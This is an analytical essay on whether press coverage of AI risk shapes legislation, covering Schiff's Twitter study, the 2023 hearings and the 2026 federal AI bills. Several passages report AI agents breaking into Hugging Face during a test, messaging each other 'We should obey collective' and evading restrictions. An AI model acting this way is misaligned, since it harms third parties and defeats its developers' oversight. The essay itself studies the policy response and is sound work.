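Suppose newspapers publish many stories about runaway AI one month and senators hold a hearing on it the next. The stories may have put the subject on the senators' agenda, as agenda-setting theory would predict. Or senators and company executives may have supplied the material for the stories, much as Entman thought American leaders did before the Gulf War. Or an event such as the break-in at Hugging Face may have caused both the stories and the hearing, in which case the hearing would have taken place even if reporters had covered the event quite differently.

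Comparing dates can rule out some of these possibilities, but coverage that precedes a hearing did not necessarily influence it, because a hearing announced weeks ahead attracts coverage before it opens. Better evidence would come from coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to events. Gary King and colleagues created such variation by persuading news outlets to publish on randomly chosen dates, and researchers could repeat their design and count the statements and proposals legislators then made. Comparing similar incidents that received very different amounts of coverage would help separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events. Researchers could also trace particular phrases from a company's report to a headline and then to a speech.

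*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), the closest study on AI, covers 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. It uses a statistical model to estimate how much one group's weekly output rose when another group's rose by one standard deviation.

| Group whose activity rises | Other group | Change in the other group's weekly output | p-value |
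|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| *New York Times* | Congress | +13.1% | 0.024 |
| Congress | *New York Times* | +8.5% | 0.010 |
| Congress | Public | +2.4% | 0.002 |
| Public | *New York Times* | +0.9% | 0.828 |
| *New York Times* | Public | −0.1% | 0.896 |

Congressional tweets and the newspaper's coverage rose and fell together, which would happen if either influenced the other or if events drove both. The percentage increases are also small in absolute terms. Members of Congress normally posted fewer than seven such tweets a week, so the 13.1 percent increase associated with the newspaper is less than one extra tweet.

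These estimates compare activity within the same week, so they cannot show who moved first. Schiff therefore also used a model that predicts each group's output from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. For Congress it has roughly this form:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁N(t−1) + c₂N(t−2) + d₁P(t−1) + d₂P(t−2) + error

C, N and P are the output of Congress, the newspaper and the public, and t is the week. If earlier coverage doesn't help predict what Congress does next, c₁ and c₂ should be close to zero. In this model the public still led Congress, and public activity accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention. The newspaper's influence was smaller and of borderline significance, with a confidence interval that included zero.

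The results give little support to the idea that coverage influences Congress by first stirring up the public, because the newspaper's output had no detectable relation to the public's tweets. But the "public" here means people who tweeted with #AI, many of whom probably worked with the technology and may not resemble ordinary newspaper readers.

The study is less informative about frames. Schiff looked for three (innovation, ethics and competition with other countries) and found a link between the groups only for innovation. An article counted as using a frame if it contained even one word from a list, and 90 percent of the *Times* articles used the innovation frame, 68 percent the ethics frame and 69 percent the competition frame. A measure that finds each frame in most articles is unlikely to detect a change of slant. Schiff also warned that the models leave out events and cannot safely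 support causal claims.

Work on state politics gives a similar ranking of influences. *Bottom Up?* analyzed more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 on many subjects. Poliscidata, a site that summarizes political science, reports that state legislators reliably followed members of Congress and their own constituents, while regional media had a more moderate effect.

Even when a frame gains attention in Congress, it may not change policy. The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. Yet *Looking through a policy window*, a study of federal AI strategy, found that concern for ethics had mostly been added on top of older economic and geopolitical aims. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, concluded that experts still largely drove the agenda. These studies all describe politics before ChatGPT.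 No published study seems to have compared press coverage of AI since then with hearings or bills, so evidence for this later period has to come from the public record.

### Warnings and hearings in 2023

In 2023, officials heard about extinction directly from company executives. On May 16, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful AI models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a line Altman had written years earlier, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. The hearing took place two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the hearing.

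British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and their joint statement already mentioned existential threats. On June 7, eight days after the extinction statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The second phrase describes AI that its makers cannot fully control, but does not attribute a motive to it.

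The sequence fits better with companies leading both officials and reporters than with reporters leading officials. Coverage may still have mattered, because a prime minister has more reason to host a summit on a subject voters have heard of. ChatGPT's release contributed to all of these events, and no country went through that spring without it, so there is no comparison case.

Some of the language of 2023 later entered a bill directly rather than through newspapers. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. Its opening findings are mostly quotations. Nine of the ten people listed under "catastrophic consequences" are business leaders, and the tenth is Geoffrey Hinton. Six of the ten entries concern jobs, and only Hinton's refers to AI killing everyone. The findings also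 quote the 2023 pause letter's question about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

That passage of the bill uses alien framing but has no legal effect. The operative sections would stop construction of data centers that develop or run AI at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and hold densely powered servers, until Congress passed laws on product review, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. They leave the question of which AI systems are dangerous to those later laws.

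Sanders openly relies on the industry's own claims. In a floor speech published in the government's GovInfo archive, he acknowledged that AI leaders might be exaggerating but said, "I think we should listen carefully to what they are saying."

### Congress after the summer of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders gave the clearest sign that coverage had reached a legislator. On September 3, 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he complained that "nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about companies losing control. The announcement framed AI as alien by quoting messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective", and it accused the companies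 of bad faith by listing their broken promises to pause.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interpreted the announcement as a bet that there was an audience for much more aggressive policy. If so, coverage matters to politicians partly because it shows them what voters are hearing. But the agents' messages came from investigators, and the break-in was real, so Sanders was responding to the event as well as the coverage.

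The summer's incidents seem to have made legislators more insistent but given them few new ideas. Sanders had introduced the data center bill in March. By June 2, six weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which opens with a title on governing frontier AI (the most advanced systems). A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, had already proposed a federal testing program. Its Senate sponsors, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, were pressing for a vote by mid-September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The word "panic" in that headline frames the senators' agreement as a product of fear.

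Advocates also used the incidents to support demands they had already been making. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked senators for binding standards in a letter that cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and the accounts of whistleblowers. The signatories wanted mandatory, independent testing before companies release models and before they use them internally.

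More pressure did not quickly produce votes. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no vote was scheduled on the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders proposals. The full title of *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) adds that none had reached the House floor.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's remarks that autumn are often hard to interpret. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4, he announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",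 according to Bloomberg.

The last two statements are compatible, since someone can accept light rules and oppose heavy ones. The larger change was that Trump went from denying the danger to conceding that there was something to manage. Several things had happened in between, including a midterm election, more warnings from the companies and weeks of news about both, and the public record does not show which of them mattered to him. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that Trump's resistance to oversight had put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. At least in September, the companies' leaders could not simply set his agenda.

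The president's words were also a poor guide to what his administration did. By early December the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the administration's existing practice as, in effect, a system of approval before release. A researcher who coded only the president's speeches would have predicted much less regulation than the companies faced.

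The dispute also did not divide neatly by party. Early AI policymaking in the United States had looked bipartisan, according to *How new issues become polarized* (2025), which surveyed 129 state legislators. In the autumn of 2026 several Republicans were still proposing rules. Hawley wanted a testing program, John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted a "kill switch", and Celeste Maloy of Utah helped write one of the strictest House proposals.

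### What the bills would regulate

The superintelligence bill defines the systems it would ban by their capabilities rather than their motives, which legislators cannot regulate unless somebody can test for them. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), proposed banning any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced on September 23 set a higher threshold. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

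The second definition comes closest to turning motive framing into law, since it presents the machine as a conspirator. But it depends on a system's capabilities, not its motives, so it also covers a system that could overthrow a government but would do so only on a person's orders. More Americans fear that kind of misuse than fear AI acting on its own.

The bill would also outlaw systems that show any of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed out that the bill's sponsors had said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their description, the bill would ban systems already in use. It would impose criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate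 violations.

The objection is strong against the bill's drafting but weaker against its purpose, because Sanders and Casar openly want to stop work on advanced AI. Their bill would pause development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. Unlike the pause, a ban would not end, so it matters a great deal whether the "precursor" clause covers models that people already use.

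Other legislators start with what companies should do. Hashim and colleagues describe three such proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main approach | What it leaves out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Bans systems by capability, pauses advanced AI, then requires charters | The sponsors' summary contains nothing on compensation for people whom AI harms |
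| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations, with power to block dangerous models | Binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Approval at release would not by itself prevent accidents during testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

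These approaches would have applied differently to the break-in at Hugging Face. The sponsors' ban would cover models like those OpenAI was testing, because one of its listed traits is an ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Requiring approval before release would not have helped, because the damage happened during a test. Under the SAFE AI Act, OpenAI would probably have been held responsible for the harm to Hugging Face, a third party that had not agreed to the test.

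The SAFE AI Act's liability rule makes developers responsible for a model's unintended actions, so it treats the model as something that acts. Courts have long treated dogs and their owners in much the same way. The law can therefore describe a machine as an agent and still hold its developer liable, although critics such as Anika Collier Navaroli worry that such descriptions let companies escape blame. Sanders and Casar, whose announcement used the most alarming language about machines, also proposed prison terms of up to 20 years and what they called "the corporate death penalty".

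A bill can also use frightening language about loss of control while placing duties on companies. Sen. Blackburn's office, in its summary of a wider AI bill, describes an evaluation program that would collect data on "loss-of-control scenarios" and on weaponization by adversaries. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request.

Companies have tried to influence this drafting too. On the day Sanders introduced his bill, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it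 already was.

### Dismissal as an argument against rules

The simplest case against regulation is that the danger is invented. Trump made that case with the word "hoax", but an incident that companies, victims and outside investigators all confirm can discredit it. Another version holds that companies exaggerate the danger so they can write rules that protect them. Anthropic's draft, in which a company known for its warnings proposed weak rules for itself, supports the claim about lobbying but not the claim about exaggeration. A company can describe a danger accurately and still prefer a law that demands little of it, and AI safety advocates, who take the danger most seriously, were among the draft's critics.

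By contrast, people who dismiss extinction as a distraction usually want different rules, on subjects such as discrimination or surveillance, and most of them are not arguing against regulation.

Schlangen's article shows that opposition doesn't require dismissal. Its headline is a complaint about punishing today's AI for "what tomorrow's AI might do", which makes the danger sound speculative, but the argument depends on the technology already being powerful. The article cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

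Trump's condition about China also accepts that guardrails may be useful but objects to their drawbacks. That argument is much older than chatbots. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets about competition with other countries rose from almost none in 2017 to about a quarter in 2019. The argument also remains persuasive after bad news better than "hoax" does, because each demonstration of what AI can do makes the technology look more dangerous and falling behind look worse.
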